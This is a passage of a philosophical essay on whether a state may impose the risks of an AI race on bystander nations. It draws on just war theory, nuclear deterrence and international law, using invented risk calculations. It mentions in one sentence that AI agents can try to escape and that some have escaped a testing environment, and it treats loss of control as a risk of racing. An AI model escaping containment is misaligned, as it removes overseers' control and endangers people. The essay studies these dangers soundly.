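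Lazar's argument uses three cases. In the first, a meteor is falling towards five strangers, and a woman with a missile launcher can divert it onto one other stranger. Most people think she may. In the second, one meteor is heading for five strangers and another for her daughter, and she has only one missile. Lazar thinks she may save her daughter, and probably must. In the third, a single meteor is heading for her daughter, and diverting it would kill a stranger. If saving her daughter matters more than saving five people, and saving five matters more than not killing one, then saving her daughter must matter more than not killing the stranger.

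Lazar illustrates this with numbers, which he says are arbitrary. Each sum adds the interests at stake to the badness of killing someone or leaving someone to die:

- not killing the stranger: 100 + 900 = 1,000
- saving the five: 5 × (100 + 110) = 1,050
- saving the daughter: 200 + 900 = 1,100.

Permissions don't always form a chain like this. In an example that Lazar adapts from Frances Kamm, you may miss an appointment to save a drowning child at great risk to yourself, and you may play golf instead of taking that risk, but you may not miss the appointment to play golf. Lazar replies that the danger, not your interest in golf, excuses you from the rescue. In the meteor cases, by contrast, the mother stands to lose the same thing each time.

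Lazar takes another counterexample more seriously. You may save yourself instead of ten strangers, and you may divert two meteors from ten people onto two others, but it isn't plausible that you may kill two people to save yourself. Lazar explains this by saying that morality may not turn us into resources for other people, which limits what we must give up to rescue them. When we refrain from killing someone, nobody is using us as a resource, because that person would have been fine if we had never existed. So the cost to the mother can't be the only reason she may divert the meteor, and her duty to her daughter must be part of the reason.

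This partly helps a defending state, because governments have duties to protect people. But the state couldn't rely only on its citizens' wish to survive.

### Babies, organs and people in the way

The main objection to prerogatives is that they seem to permit far too much. If people may favour themselves, it would seem that they may also eat a baby to avoid starving, or trample to death someone who innocently blocks their escape.

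Quong and Lazar both answer by limiting how we may kill. Quong relies on his principle that we may not exploit people or the space they occupy, so I may not eat the baby or topple the man on the narrow bridge.

Lazar's permission covers killing one innocent person to save one associate, and only if the killer gains nothing from the victim's presence. He denies that a mother may kill a stranger for his organs to save her daughter, or that a society may set up hospitals to do this for everyone. It is less clear that his view forbids killing the man on the bridge, since the killer gains nothing from that man's presence. The Encyclopedia says that even with these limits, such theories conflict with common opinion in many cases.

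The bar on exploiting people does nothing for the Belizeans, since an American AI project has no use for them.

Helen Frowe's *Help!* (2026) rejects the view that we may refuse to rescue people because we have a prerogative to care more about ourselves. Frowe argues that the duty to rescue is limited because we have only a limited duty to use ourselves as a means for the benefit of others, and she links our right to refuse to the wrongness of other people forcing us. On this account, you may keep your kidney for much the same reason that nobody may cut it out of you. That reason doesn't depend on caring more about yourself, so there is no prerogative to extend from refusing help to doing harm.

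If Frowe is right, the United States may perhaps decline to spend its wealth protecting Belize from China, since protecting it would be a rescue. But it doesn't follow that the United States may endanger Belize to protect itself. Holding back from a race would not use Americans for the Belizeans' benefit, because if the United States didn't exist, Belize would face no danger from American AI. Lazar, who accepts a similar principle about using people, would agree, but would add that duties to loved ones can still outweigh a duty not to harm. Frowe's account of rescue doesn't by itself show that they can't.

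### How close are compatriots?

McMahan has two objections to Lazar that matter for racing. In his *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, he points out that the mother redirects a meteor that was going to kill somebody anyway. Philippa Foot compared the trolley case with one in which doctors can save five patients only by releasing a gas that will kill a sixth. Most people who would turn the trolley would not release the gas. McMahan thinks that if the mother could save her child only by setting off a bomb that would kill a bystander, she probably may not do it. Racing is closer to setting off the bomb than to redirecting the meteor, at least where the danger is loss of control.

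But he allows that a mother might be permitted to kill a bystander as a side effect of saving her child, even if the child could not permissibly do the same to save himself. He thinks such a permission is plausible only for the closest relationships, and that nobody may kill a bystander as a side effect of saving a neighbour. He adds that a soldier almost never knows that a particular killing is necessary to save someone as close to him as his child, and can usually know only that it may slightly reduce the risk.

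Compatriots are more distant than neighbours. Most of the 340 million Americans will never meet one another, and sharing a passport is a weak relationship. Obeying the same laws and paying for each other's pensions may give citizens other reasons to favour one another, but those reasons best support giving citizens benefits. Showing that they also permit endangering foreigners takes a further argument.

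In this paper, Lazar deliberately leaves aside duties to compatriots as such and relies on citizens' duties to the family and friends they happen to have in the same country. He counts Thomas Hurka among the few philosophers more sympathetic to letting special duties override serious duties not to harm. In his 2005 article on proportionality in war, Hurka accepts that a nation may, within limits, care somewhat more about its own people than about foreigners. This middle position seems sensible, since it's hard to believe either that a government must give its own citizens and foreigners equal weight or that a border makes a foreigner's life count for almost nothing.

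An advocate of racing could reply that ordinary wars kill many people who aren't liable, yet we still think some wars are justified. Lazar makes this point in *A Reply to McMahan* and concludes that lesser-evil justifications must play a bigger part in just war theory than Michael Walzer, and until recently McMahan, had thought. But Lazar is talking about soldiers, and he holds that killing an innocent soldier is less wrong than killing an innocent civilian, because the soldier is more likely to be liable, has usually chosen some danger and can fight back. McMahan doubts that defencelessness matters, since that would imply that bombing a soldier is worse than shooting him at close range. Even if it doesn't, the Belizeans have a strong complaint, because they are certainly not liable and haven't chosen the danger.

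### Can a government act on its citizens' permissions?

Suppose each American may give extra weight to her own family. The government isn't a member of anyone's family, so it needs some way to acquire that permission.

Lazar imagines a village with no government, which marauders attack on horseback with an innocent person tied to each horse. The villagers can't defend themselves without endangering these people, but Lazar thinks their duties to their families help to justify the defence. Afterwards they choose their best fighters to stand guard. When the marauders return, it would be strange if the guards were permitted to do less than the villagers had been. So he thinks armed forces act on behalf of the people who authorise them.

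His other comparison is with a bailiff. If you owe me money, a stranger can't take your car, but a bailiff I have authorised can. Lazar replies to the worry that nobody else can act on my reasons by distinguishing two kinds of concern. I may want to be the one who brings up my son, but if someone is trying to kill him, I want him to be safe, whoever protects him. Cécile Fabre and Saba Bazargan-Forward have argued along similar lines. Bazargan-Forward, who came up with the case of the sleeping lookout, thinks that people can vest their agent-relative permissions in a proxy.

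A proxy has only the permissions its principals can give it. If a mother may not set off the bomb, she can't authorise the government to do it for her. Lazar's village also differs from an AI race in an important way, because the innocent people in his example are tied to the attackers' horses. A closer comparison would be villagers who stop the marauders by starting a forest fire that might burn down the next village. The people in that village have families too, and they never authorised the guards.

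Lazar's reliance on families is also a problem because families cross borders. Many Belizeans have relatives in the United States. If a state gets its permission from its citizens' duties to the people they love, a Belizean American in Los Angeles might authorise it to protect her children but not to endanger her parents in Belize. Lazar admits such exceptions and thinks a state may concentrate on the duties that most of its members share. That may be good enough for an army defending its territory, but it seems less fair to people like her when the people they love are the ones at risk.

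Authorisation could also affect how much harm is proportionate. In *Authorization and The Morality of War* (2016), Lazar argues that there is a moral reason against fighting without the community's authority, and that those who fight with it can act on its members' reasons. If democracies are better at getting this authority, some wars will be proportionate for them but not for other states. An American official might conclude that his country may take more risks in an AI race than China may, even though Chinese parents, who can't vote against their government, love their children just as much.

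American voters may not have authorised the risk either. A president who tells them the danger is a hoax can't easily claim they agreed to impose it on others. A private company has a weaker claim, since its customers and shareholders haven't asked it to defend their families.

### Counting each citizen five times

Assume that the government has overcome all these difficulties and may count each American as five people. On the same invented figures, with a required ratio of 5, the calculation becomes:

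5 × 0.20 × 0.3 × 340,000,000 = 102,000,000

Largest permitted added risk = 102,000,000 ÷ 32,500,000,000 ≈ 0.3%

If the United States counts each of its citizens' lives five times, its 340 million people weigh as much as 1.7 billion, while bystander nations have 6.5 billion people. The limit on added risk rises from about one chance in 1,600 to about one in 320, but the two percentage points of added risk in the earlier example are still more than six times that limit.

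Five is also a generous weight. In Lazar's model, the mother's reasons to save her daughter come to 1,100 and her reasons to save each of the five strangers come to 210, so the daughter counts for slightly more than five strangers. His numbers are arbitrary, but any numbers that led to the same verdict would also have to put her above all five. A government that used a fivefold weight would treat every citizen roughly as a mother treats her child. It would also exactly cancel the required ratio, permitting one innocent death for each death averted, which is as far as Lazar's own argument goes.

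His account might not allow the fivefold weight to apply to all the harm of domination. He denies that duties to family and friends can justify war against an enemy that threatens only a country's territory or political institutions. Suppose a third of the harm of Chinese domination would be deaths and injuries and the rest would be lost political freedom. If only the deaths and injuries counted fivefold, the limit would be about 0.15%.

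So far the calculation has also ignored the danger that racing poses to Americans, which a government that favours them ought to care about most. On the invented figures, protection from domination is worth 0.06 of a death to each American, and the added risk has to come off that:

weight × 340,000,000 × (0.06 − added risk) ≥ 5 × 6,500,000,000 × added risk

The table gives the largest added risk that each weight would permit.

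| Weight of each citizen | Danger to Americans ignored | Danger to Americans counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 3.1% |

Extra concern for a state's own citizens is a poor reason to take a risk that might kill them. If the danger to Americans is included, the U.S. government would have to count each citizen as about 48 foreigners to justify two percentage points of risk. No weight could justify 6%, because Americans would then lose as much as they gained.

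Giving its own citizens extra weight would make little difference for a government that claimed to protect everyone outside China. Counting each American five times and everyone else once would raise its limit only from about 1.3% to 1.5%.

By the same calculation, if Chinese officials feared American domination as much as Americans fear Chinese domination, and counted each of their 1.4 billion citizens five times, their limit would be about 1.3%. Belizeans would then have to accept about four times as much danger from China as from the United States, only because China has more citizens to favour.

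## How have wars, nuclear weapons and international law treated uninvolved states?

Governments at war have often put their own citizens ahead of people in uninvolved countries, and some publicly explained why. They argued, much as advocates of AI racing do, that the enemy was about to gain something dangerous, that there was no time to wait, and that the small country in the way would be better off in the end. We know how these cases turned out, but they were wartime attacks, whereas a state that trains an AI model attacks nobody. Nuclear testing and the danger of nuclear winter are closer to racing in that respect.

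### Copenhagen, Belgium and Norway

In 1807 Napoleon dominated the Continent, and Britain depended on its navy. Denmark was neutral and had a large fleet. British ministers heard from several sources that Napoleon meant to force Denmark into the war and use its ships. Spencer Perceval, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, thought it would be madness to wait until Napoleon did so.

Britain first offered Denmark an alliance, a subsidy and a promise to return the fleet after the war. The Danes refused, although most of their army was on the southern border, facing a possible French invasion. British troops then surrounded Copenhagen and bombarded it from 2 to 5 September, burning more than a thousand buildings. By one count they killed about 195 civilians, but other estimates are much higher. The Danes surrendered, and Britain took 18 of their largest warships.

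The threat was real. On 31 July, the day after the first British ships sailed, Napoleon ordered his foreign minister to tell Denmark to prepare for war with Britain or face invasion. But Britain may have had a less harmful way to meet the threat. Within a week, a British squadron cut off the island where Copenhagen stands from the rest of Denmark. Perhaps the squadron could have stayed there and the army could have left the city alone. That would have been risky, because the straits sometimes froze, and a Swedish army had crossed them on the ice in 1658.

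The House of Commons rejected a motion of censure over Britain's 1807 seizure of the Danish fleet at Copenhagen by 224 votes to 64. One opposition politician privately admitted that his side would probably have given the same order. The historian Hilary Barnes has called the decision rash and calamitous. It certainly made an enemy of Denmark, which joined Napoleon, fought Britain until 1814 and lost Norway in the peace. Only four of the captured battleships saw active service again.

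Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914 to reach France, although it had promised to respect Belgium's neutrality. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg told the German parliament that "necessity knows no law" and that France could wait but Germany couldn't. He admitted that the invasion was illegal and wrong, and promised to make amends afterwards.

Michael Walzer, a leading just war theorist, thinks this plea holds only if invading Belgium was necessary to avoid defeat and avoiding defeat was morally necessary. He thinks it fails on both counts. Germany had other ways to defend its territory, and its generals chose the Belgian route because it promised a quick victory before Russia was fully engaged. Defeat would have cost Germany some provinces and colonies but would not have ended its existence. German troops killed more than 5,000 Belgian civilians in the first months and occupied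 most of the country for four years. People almost everywhere, including many Germans, condemned the invasion, and it helped bring Britain into the war.

Norway is a harder case because the threat was Nazism. Germany got much of its iron ore from northern Sweden. When the Baltic froze in winter, German ships collected the ore at the Norwegian port of Narvik and sailed home through Norway's coastal waters, where the British navy could not legally intercept them. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, wanted to stop the shipments. One plan was to send troops through Norway and Sweden to help Finland against the Soviet Union, but only one battalion would have reached Finland, while three divisions held the railway and the mines. Norway refused to let the troops through, and Finland made peace before the troops could sail.

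Churchill then pressed for a smaller step, laying mines in Norwegian waters to force the ore ships out to sea. The navy laid them on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded the next day, mainly in response to months of British planning that its agents had followed. Britain had helped expose Norway to attack but couldn't defend it. Germany occupied the country for five years, and the German ore supply was safe for the rest of the war.

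Walzer agrees with Churchill that defeating Nazism was morally necessary, but not that mining Norwegian waters was necessary to defeat it. In April 1940 the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and Britain still had great confidence in its navy. Like the Germans in 1914, the British were seeking a quick victory rather than trying to escape defeat. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders of aggression against Norway. Walzer thinks it would have been better if the British had also admitted that laying the mines broke international law.

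### Churchill and the small nations

Churchill claimed to be acting for the Norwegians as well, telling the Cabinet that "small nations must not tie our hands when we are fighting for their rights." An American official who said the United States was racing to save Belize from Chinese domination would be making much the same claim.

Walzer calls this reasoning a sliding scale, on which a state with a more just cause may set aside more rights. He objects that Britain's good cause could increase its rights against Germany but could not reduce the rights of the Norwegians, who had not threatened anyone. Churchill may have been right that a German victory would be fatal for them, and Walzer thinks Churchill was entitled to urge them to fight. But the Norwegians were entitled to judge the danger for themselves, even if they judged it badly. This fits the earlier idea that a defender may not count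 benefits that people have refused.

Walzer allows one exception, which he calls a supreme emergency. A state may override the rights of innocent people if it faces an extreme and imminent danger and has run out of other ways to resist. His example is Britain between the fall of France in 1940 and the summer of 1942. He hesitantly suggests that a threat to massacre or enslave a single nation could be enough. Even then, the victims keep their rights, and the leaders who override them must bear the guilt.

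Some people fear that a Chinese lead in AI would mean permanent subjugation, and that danger might be extreme enough to justify harming uninvolved states. It is harder to argue that the danger is close or that the United States has run out of alternatives. If Churchill acted too early when his country was already at war with Hitler, an American government that endangers Belize to prevent a future Chinese lead is acting much earlier.

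Walzer's rule restricts the violation of innocent people's rights and leaves states free to prepare in ways that respect them. Britain was right to build fighter aircraft in the 1930s, long before any supreme emergency, and doing so did not endanger Norwegians. An advocate of racing could cite this example and argue that a rule allowing racing only at the last minute never allows it, because nobody can start a large AI programme the week before a rival finishes one. But the example only supports preparing early in ways that do not endanger bystanders.

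The main difference from all three cases is that racing crosses no border. Denmark, Belgium and Norway each had a right to keep foreign forces out, and the attackers plainly violated it. Belize has no comparable right to stop Americans from training AI models in California, so we can't condemn racing just by pointing to Belgium. Norway is the closest case, because laying the mines did little damage by itself and Norway suffered mostly from the German response. If American racing leads China to race, Belizeans could similarly be harmed by a reaction that American planners should have expected.

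The harm from the attacks on neutrals was also limited. Belgium and Norway recovered their independence and the Danes rebuilt Copenhagen, but a country like Belize could not recover from human extinction.

### Tests that went wrong

Nuclear testing is a better comparison, since a state that tests a bomb on its own territory isn't attacking anyone. Before the first test in July 1945, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but Stafford and colleagues report that physicists kept worrying until the test. They went ahead partly because the United States had feared that Germany was building a bomb, though Germany had surrendered by then.

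The race had continued after its original justification had gone. The physicists had good reason to think the world would survive, and it did. But nobody outside a small secret group had any say, and if the physicists had been wrong, people in neutral countries would have died with everyone else. This is the closest precedent for an AI project that takes a small chance of killing everybody.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device the previous August, and both countries were hurrying. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that the more common form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout landed on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utrik. Americans evacuated the people of Rongelap about two days later,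 by which time many had radiation sickness.

The fallout also landed on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat fishing outside the zone the Americans had declared dangerous. All 23 men aboard fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japan was not a party to the arms race, and the crew had obeyed the only warning they had. Their position was much like that of the Belizeans. The Marshallese were in an even worse position, because the United States was governing their islands on behalf of the United Nations and so owed them more than it owed people it did not govern.

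The experts behind the Castle Bravo test were wrong about how powerful their device would be, and they had drawn the danger zone based on that mistake. AI developers are also sometimes surprised by what a new model can do, and precautions based on a forecast of its abilities fail when the forecast is wrong. Castle Bravo also shows that harm to bystanders can lead rivals to accept limits. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as any underground test that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. They kept competing and tested underground for decades, but with much less danger to fishermen.

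Racing states could try something similar by agreeing to run their most dangerous experiments only in isolated facilities. This would protect outsiders from some accidents without ending the race. Isolation would work less well than it did for bombs because AI agents can try to escape, and OpenAI's agents have already escaped a testing environment. The treaty also followed years of protest, and France and China didn't join it.

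In 1973 Australia and New Zealand, which had no part in France's nuclear tests in Polynesia, sued France at the International Court of Justice over the fallout. The Court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on either country while it considered the case, but France continued testing. The following year France announced that it would move its tests underground. The Court held that this promise was binding and that nothing remained to decide, so it never ruled on whether the tests had been legal.

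Stafford and colleagues mention other dangers that can reach neutral countries without anyone meaning to attack them. Pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons developed by the American government. Stolen software is probably the most realistic comparison for the near future. Thieves might steal an AI system that a state built to protect itself, and they may not care whether they harm a hospital in Belize City.

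### Famine in countries that stay out

A nuclear war could kill far more people in uninvolved countries than any nuclear test. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, modelled crops, fisheries and livestock after wars of different sizes. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

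In the largest India–Pakistan war modeled, about 2.5 billion people would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year, compared with around 160 million killed immediately. India and Pakistan together have only about 1.7 billion people, so at least 800 million of the hungry would live in other countries.

These figures assume, among other things, that countries stop trading food. Governments that kept their grain would then share responsibility for the famine with those that fired the missiles, though it would be hard to blame a country for feeding its own people first. The amount of soot is a larger uncertainty. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a regional war and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than these figures assume. Yuning Shi and colleagues (2025) modelled maize alone and found that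 world production would fall by about 7% after a small regional war and about 80% after the largest war they considered. They varied the amount of soot, so their work doesn't settle how much a given war would produce.

Like the dangers of an AI race, nuclear winter is uncertain and would mostly affect people who had no part in the conflict. It also shows how much danger nuclear states have been willing to impose on others. For most of the time since the 1950s, Washington and Moscow have kept arsenals that might starve Belize, without asking its permission. An advocate of racing might say that the world has accepted this risk, so it can accept the risks of AI too.

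Bystander nations have accepted the risk from nuclear deterrence only in the sense that they couldn't stop it. In 2017, 122 states, none of which had nuclear weapons, voted for a treaty prohibiting them. Belize joined the treaty in 2020. If supporting the treaty counts as refusing the risk, the history of nuclear deterrence gives bystander nations a grievance and does little to justify an AI race.

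### What philosophers of deterrence said about third parties

Nuclear deterrence led philosophers to ask when a state may endanger people who have done it no harm. They mostly discussed civilians in the enemy country, but some of their arguments also apply to neutral countries.

Gregory Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, whose first chapter appeared in 1978, begins with a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people in the attacking country and in other countries, and might put enough fallout and ash into the atmosphere to destroy humanity. Yet Kavka thinks it could be right to form the intention, because it would very probably prevent the attack. He treats this as a paradox, since we normally think it is wrong to intend to do something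 wrong.

Some of Kavka's opponents thought that deterrence wrongly uses innocent people by putting them at risk. He answered with an example in which dynamite is about to explode in your room, and you can escape serious injury only by throwing it out of the window, where it might injure passers-by. He thinks you may throw it, provided the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms and actual harm is very unlikely. Facing the explosion yourself would be more virtuous, though even that is doubtful if your family is in the room too. Kavka therefore thinks the case for imposing risk is stronger for a nation, whose members mostly want to protect each other.

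Kavka's argument is among the most favourable to racing in the literature on deterrence, but it still requires the expected benefits to be large enough relative to the harms. Kavka does not name a ratio. A generous reading requires only that the benefits at least equal the harms, which is the ratio of 1 in the earlier table. Even that ratio did not permit two percentage points of added risk for the sake of Americans alone.

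Throwing the dynamite out of the window also moves an existing danger, whereas racing mostly adds one. Deterrence differs from racing too, because it works only if nobody fires the missiles. A state can deter its enemy just by intending to fire, but a racing state has to build a dangerous superintelligence to gain its advantage, so its plan endangers bystanders even when it succeeds.

Gerald Dworkin, one of Kavka's opponents, proposed the stricter rule that a state threatening retaliation must be able to show the people it endangers that they benefit on the whole. Belize could reasonably demand this of the United States. Kavka thinks the rule is too strict, because we quarantine people with infectious diseases without showing that quarantine is good for them, and we allow cars without showing that every non-driver gains. Kavka may be right about a general rule, but unlike a person in quarantine,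 Belize is not itself the source of the danger.

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) remarked that people who feared nuclear war more than the Soviets tended to oppose nuclear weapons, while those who feared the Soviets more tended to support them, and that each side played down the other's fear. The dispute over AI is similar, with loss of control in place of nuclear war and China in place of the Soviet Union.

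Others accepted deterrence and tried to make it less dangerous. Walzer approved of it reluctantly, since it threatens something evil but only to keep that evil from happening. *In Defense of Realism* (1997), a commentary on his work, describes how he wanted to resist the view that war, like a flood or an earthquake, is beyond moral judgement. Joseph Nye argued in his 1986 book that governments have obligations to foreigners, especially to reduce the risk of harm to innocent third parties. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), he held that some risk is unavoidable and the moral task is to lower it.

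Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes that the United States aim at its adversaries' military forces and leaders instead of their populations. That would spare many enemy civilians, but would protect neutral countries only if it also produced less fallout and soot. The general approach still carries over to AI, because a government that insists on competing can choose narrower systems when they would do the job and avoid experiments whose failure would spread across borders. Nye's principle doesn't show that a state may race. Some nuclear risk has become unavoidable because the weapons already exist and nobody knows how to get rid of them all safely, but racing is still avoidable because nobody has built a superintelligence yet.

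### The law of neutrality

The Hague Conventions of 1907 contain the classic rules on neutral states in wartime. A neutral country's territory is inviolable, and the countries at war may not move troops or supplies across it. In return, the neutral country must not let either side use its territory, and it must treat both sides alike. It need not stop private companies from selling weapons to either side or giving either side use of their telegraph cables, but any restrictions it imposes must apply equally to both.

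The law of neutrality governs armed conflict, so it does not apply directly to an AI race. It would begin to matter if the race led to war, for example if one side bombed a datacentre in a third country. Applied to AI competition by analogy, its rules would be fairly lenient. Taiwan would not stop being neutral just because its companies sold chips to one competitor. Singapore could let companies from both superpowers rent its datacentres, as a neutral country in 1914 could leave its telegraph open. A government that lent one side public money or land would have a weaker claim to neutrality.

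In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the principle of neutrality, "whatever its content", applies to all international armed conflict, whatever weapons are used. The small island state of Nauru had argued that the principle protects neutral countries from damage that drifts across their borders as well as from invading armies. The Court quoted this argument without clearly endorsing it, and did not say whether fallout or famine from a nuclear war would violate neutral states' rights.

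The Court also found that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal. It added, by the president's casting vote after the judges split seven to seven, that it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. Aschenbrenner's talk of "the free world's very survival" sounds like an appeal to that undecided case, but the Court did not rule that a state may do anything to survive.

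Another part of the opinion is more useful to Belize because it also covers peacetime. The Court said that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. Environmental duties do not remove the right of self-defence, it added, but a state must consider the environment when judging whether its defence is necessary and proportionate. The duty to prevent serious cross-border harm usually requires a state to take care rather than prevent all harm. A government that made its companies test their systems thoroughly might therefore meet this duty, while one that ignored its own safety standards to move faster would find it hard to argue that it had. Lawyers developed the duty mainly for problems like smoke and polluted rivers, and no court has yet applied it to an escaped AI system.

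### Self-defence and countries that cannot help

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with an exception for self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers think an imminent attack also justifies self-defence. A rival's lead in AI is neither an actual nor an imminent attack, so the United States would violate the Charter if it bombed Chinese datacentres merely because China was ahead. The Charter does not forbid racing either, because building a model is not a use of force, and it has few provisions that cover the risk racing imposes on other countries.

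Some governments claim that they may use force in another country without its consent when that country is "unwilling or unable" to stop an armed group from attacking them. The United States relied on this claim when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* follows the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in tracing the claim to the law of neutrality. The claim would matter to a bystander nation if a danger came from inside its territory.

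Terranova worries that if armed groups use AI as a weapon, the poorest countries will be the first to lose their protection, although they have done nothing wrong, because they are the least able to stop such attacks. She would drop the word "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, and she also recommends more regulation of AI and more investment in defence. Walzer, by contrast, says in his discussion of raids against terrorists that if a state really can't police its territory and other countries suffer as a result, those countries may police it themselves.

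The earlier example of a runaway AI system attacking American hospitals from servers in Belize City falls between these positions. Lawyers would have to stretch the doctrine to cover the system, which would be neither a state nor a group of people. Walzer's reasoning would probably let the Americans shut down the servers. Terranova's proposal would make them ask Belize first, which seems right if there is time, since Belize would want the system gone too. But a government's inability to control its territory could at most weaken its claim to keep foreign police out, and would not affect the rights of the patients on ventilators.

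### The plea of necessity

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when states are responsible for breaking international law. Courts often rely on the articles, although they are not a treaty. Two of them are relevant to harm to bystanders.

Article 21 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility provides that an act is not wrongful if it is a lawful measure of self-defence under the UN Charter. According to the Commission's commentary, this excuses conduct towards the attacker but leaves open the effect on third states. Lawyers therefore treat harm to an attacker and harm to a bystander as separate questions, as some philosophers do.

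Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity for breaking an obligation only if breaking it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The plea fails if the state contributed to the situation, which the commentary takes to mean a substantial contribution.

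If Belize showed that American AI racing breached the duty to prevent serious harm across borders, and the United States pleaded necessity, the United States would have to show that racing was the only way to stop China. Under the commentary, the plea fails if another lawful way exists, even a more expensive or less convenient one. Refusing to negotiate would therefore weaken the American case legally as well as ethically. The United States would also need evidence of the peril, not just fear of it, although some uncertainty about the future is acceptable.

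The International Court of Justice applied these conditions in 1997. Hungary had abandoned a joint project to dam the Danube, saying that the dams threatened its water and wildlife. The Court accepted that protecting the environment was an essential interest and that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. But it found that Hungary had not established such a danger, had other ways to respond and had helped to bring the situation about. Advocates of racing could use the point about distant dangers, because a rival's dominance might be years away and still be impossible to prevent if they waited until it arrived. But they would need to show that this dominance was practically certain, and current evidence about China falls far short of showing that.

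The condition about other states' interests is the hardest for a racing state to meet, since a country's survival is an essential interest if anything is. Article 25 lets a state rely on a peril to its own interests before any harm has happened, so it would be odd to count a danger to Belizeans only after it has harmed them. This weakens an argument the United States might make, that a small risk does not impair anything because Belize will most likely be fine.

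Article 25 is stricter on this point than the proportionality formula, which allowed a state to kill one bystander if doing so prevented enough deaths elsewhere. Under Article 25, saving many people doesn't excuse seriously injuring another state's essential interests. A philosopher might think this goes too far, since it would seem to condemn a state that sacrificed one small country to save the rest of the world. But the Commission was writing for governments, which have usually found it easy to convince themselves that they acted from necessity. Bethmann Hollweg would have failed every part of the Commission's test, and Churchill would have failed at least the requirement that no other option existed.

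A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation. This condition could prevent both competitors from using the plea, since each has done a good deal to alarm the other. A court would have to decide how much each contribution mattered, which is harder than it was in Hungary's case, where the Court could trace events through treaties and letters. Belize would not need to know which competitor started it if both had contributed substantially.

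## May bystander nations resist, and what are they owed?

Suppose the United States could show that racing would prevent far more harm than it risked, and that nothing less harmful would work. The Belizeans would still have their right not to be killed, so they could ask whether they may resist the Americans who endanger them. Philosophers discuss this question using Defensive Trolley, a variation on Trolley described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Engineer is about to turn the runaway trolley away from five people and towards Workman. Workman has a grenade that will destroy the switch and kill Engineer. If he throws it, he will live and the trolley will hit the five.

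Many people think he may throw it. This is surprising, because Attacker may not fight back in Murder. If they are right, two people could each be justified in trying to kill the other. Some philosophers find this paradoxical, but permissions often conflict. For example, two people running for the last seat on a bus may each try to get it.

### Four answers to Defensive Trolley

Steinhoff (2014), in *Justifying Defense against Non-Responsible Threats and Justified Aggressors*, argues that people in Workman's position may kill. In his example, a pilot is about to bomb an ammunition factory in a justified attack, knowing that the blast will also kill innocent civilians. Steinhoff holds that the civilians have a right that the pilot not attack them, so by attacking he makes himself liable to defensive force, however good his reasons. The civilians don't become liable by shooting back, because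 the pilot forced the choice on them and could still turn his plane round. Steinhoff adds that the pilot may defend himself too, because the good his mission does justified it from the start.

Jeff McMahan once found it "hard to believe" that the civilians may not defend themselves. He has since changed his mind, though Steinhoff complains that he hasn't argued enough for the change. McMahan argues that liability depends on who should, as a matter of justice, bear an unavoidable harm, and that justice gives no reason to place it on someone acting justifiably. On this view, Workman may not kill Engineer. But McMahan thinks Workman may save himself without hurting her, for example by jamming the switch by remote control, even though the five will then die.

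Jonathan Quong agrees that Engineer isn't liable, because she doesn't treat Workman as if he had no rights. But he thinks Workman may give his own life special weight and kill her, at least when this doesn't stop the five from being saved. This would be the case if the trolley had already left the main track and Engineer were holding down a lever that keeps its brakes off.

Steinhoff attacks the idea of special weight with a case called Tiger. You are devoted to a rock star, Albert, whom you have never met, and you would die for him. A tiger is chasing Albert and a stranger, Bernie, and the only boat can carry just one of them. Bernie is faster and would reach it first, so you shoot him to save Albert. Steinhoff argues that valuing a life highly doesn't permit you to kill for it. He agrees that a parent may turn a trolley away from her child and onto a stranger, but he attributes this to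 her duty to protect the child, which she would have even if she secretly wished the child dead. If he is right, Quong's answer does little to help Workman, who has no such duty to himself. It may help the government of Belize more, because governments have a duty to protect their people.

Helen Frowe gives the strictest answer. She thinks we normally have a duty to save people when we can do so at no risk to ourselves and without harming anyone disproportionately. If Engineer has a lesser-evil justification, she can save the five this way, so she must turn the trolley. Frowe argues that morality can't require Engineer to turn it and also permit Workman to stop her. On this view, Workman may not even jam the switch, and he may not kill Engineer to save himself once the five are safe.

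This argument is weakest in its claim that Engineer must turn the trolley. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most writers who consider the question, including Judith Jarvis Thomson, think that Engineer may turn it but doesn't have to, because morality can't compel her to kill. If turning it is optional, Workman can be allowed to prevent it without contradiction. A racing government would probably side with Frowe, since it usually says that protecting its citizens is its duty.

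### Refusing, pressing and sabotaging

None of the four wrote about AI, so applying their answers to it means extending them.

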